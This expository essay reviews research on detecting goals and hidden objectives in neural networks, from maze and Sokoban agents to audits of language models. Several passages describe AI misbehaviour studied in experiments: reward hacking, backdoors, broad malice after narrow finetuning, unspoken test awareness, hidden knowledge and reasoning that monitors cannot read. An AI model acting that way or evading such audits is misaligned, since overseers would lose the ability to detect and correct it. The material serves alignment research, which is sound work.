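Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always within five squares of the top right corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined what goals a network trained this way had learned.

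A layer in the middle of the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were strongest near the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers edited their activations by hand and also replaced them with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. The mouse then often headed for the location marked by the new activations, although the picture of the maze had not changed. Sometimes changing a single activation was enough to redirect it. The edits only partly controlled where the mouse went, and moving the real cheese worked better than any of them.

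These channels nearly fit the definition of a represented goal, since they represent a place and steer the mouse towards it. But the experiment doesn't show whether they encode a goal or a belief. An edit may have changed only where the network located the cheese, not the mouse's goal of reaching it. In that case, the goal lies in the later weights that turn "cheese here" into "go here", and an engineer who wanted the mouse to avoid cheese would have to change those weights instead.

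The 11 channels also don't explain the trips to the corner. Turner and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, and that it represents the cheese's location redundantly. An editing experiment can show that a state matters in the situations tested, but it can't rule out that other states matter elsewhere. Suppose the parcel robot's network gives the depot a pull of 1 and, when the battery is below 10%, gives the charger a pull of 3. Engineers who test it only with a full battery will find the depot, confirm its role by moving it, and see no sign of the charger's pull. To rule out other goals, they would need a complete account of the network, which nobody has for a large network.

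Discrete activations would have made little difference to this search. The researchers could find the channels by eye because the network preserves the layout of the maze, so a bright spot in a channel corresponds to a visible square. A binary grid with a 1 at the cheese would have been slightly easier to read, but a binary code without that layout would have been much harder.

### A plan that researchers can read and change

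Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network trained on Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in planner, solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This suggested that the network was planning.

In 2025 Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the network's memory, which holds 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict from a square's numbers whether the player would later step onto that square and from which direction, and other probes to predict which way a box would leave it. These probes worked much better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the memory contained information about future moves that was not easy to read from the picture.

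To check that the network used this information, Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to its memory at chosen squares, in levels with a short route and a long one. When these additions encoded the long route, the agent usually took it. They also watched plans form as the network extended routes from the boxes and from the targets, and dropped those that didn't work.

The plan's content is nearly discrete, since each square has one of five labels (four directions or "never"), but the network stores it in continuous numbers that a simple probe can read. As with the maze, the layout helped a lot, because the researchers knew which numbers belonged to which square. They also knew what a Sokoban plan consists of. A plan shows where the agent intends to go but not why, so the researchers still had to get the goal of moving boxes onto targets from the rules of the game. But a monitor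 that could read the next 20 moves might catch a dangerous move without knowing the agent's goal.

### Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

A language model has no board that researchers can compare its activations with. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could still find an objective hidden in one. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than separate habits.

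Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only chat with the model and failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including conversations with the model, searches of the training data and a sparse autoencoder, whose active items pointed to reward models and their biases. They mainly read these items rather than editing them to test their effect. The experimenters could confirm the answer only because they had planted the objective themselves. The training documents, which are discrete text, helped the teams a lot. Even if the model's activations had been discrete, someone would still have had to work out what each state meant.

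Shone and Dunlap searched for trained-in behaviours by comparing each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the version before finetuning. They applied this to three kinds of model:

- models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt
- models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code
- models that picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

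Comparing the model before and after finetuning showed which neurons were responsible for each behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used this to build auditing methods that work from the weights. Finetuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, which makes the changes easier to describe. The causal evidence is largely that they could steer models using neurons. It helps that both versions of the model share a fixed list of units, which is as true of continuous neurons as it would be of discrete ones.

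They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If the same holds for goals, further training could stop a model from showing a goal without removing the goal.

A third approach translates activations into sentences, much as Chalmers's thought log would. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Both are rewarded when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers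 checked these findings with other methods. Automated auditors with this tool also did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data.

The descriptions are discrete and readable, but the training does not directly reward them for being true. In principle, the two models could learn a code in which "blue door" means something else and still restore the vector well. A thought log of this kind therefore needs the same editing tests as any other detector.

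### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Most of these audits concern behaviours that researchers trained into a finished model with a small, specialised set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Amplifying the average shift often makes the model produce text about the subject of those examples. A goal that formed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

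Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much it matters how a quirk is planted in a model. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method added the quirk to the data used in the model's original preference training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer. This is closer to how an unwanted goal might arise in practice.

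One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been worked into the original preference training. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the first ones' answers. These imitators showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's accuracy fell to 16.3%, and to 5.6% if the teacher had learned its quirk through preference training. A likely reason is that the imitators never saw the oddly written examples that had left a trace in their teachers.

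Continuity can't explain these differences, because all the models have continuous activations and the researchers compared models with the same architecture. Whether a behaviour was easy or hard to find depended on how it entered the model. Simply mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that mixing made their methods less successful.

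The experiments are a limited guide to finding dangerous goals. The models have only about a billion parameters, and a taste for Italian food is very different from a plan to deceive people. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but they did not test this. Their best results also usually required a version of the model without the quirk for comparison. Engineers often have no such version of a leading model, because when a goal forms along with the model's other abilities, no earlier version lacks only the goal.

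### What safety reviews rely on

AI companies have to judge their models' goals with these imperfect tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, on models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, on how it trained the current models, and on tests of their behaviour and internal workings. The report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

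The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or evidence that training had given the models good goals. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

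METR (2025) had reached a similar judgement about Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether a model does well on an alignment test simply because training taught it to pass.

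Arguments that rely on models' limited capabilities get weaker as models improve, and reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and now works more on detecting misaligned reasoning in activations and finding out why a model misbehaved.
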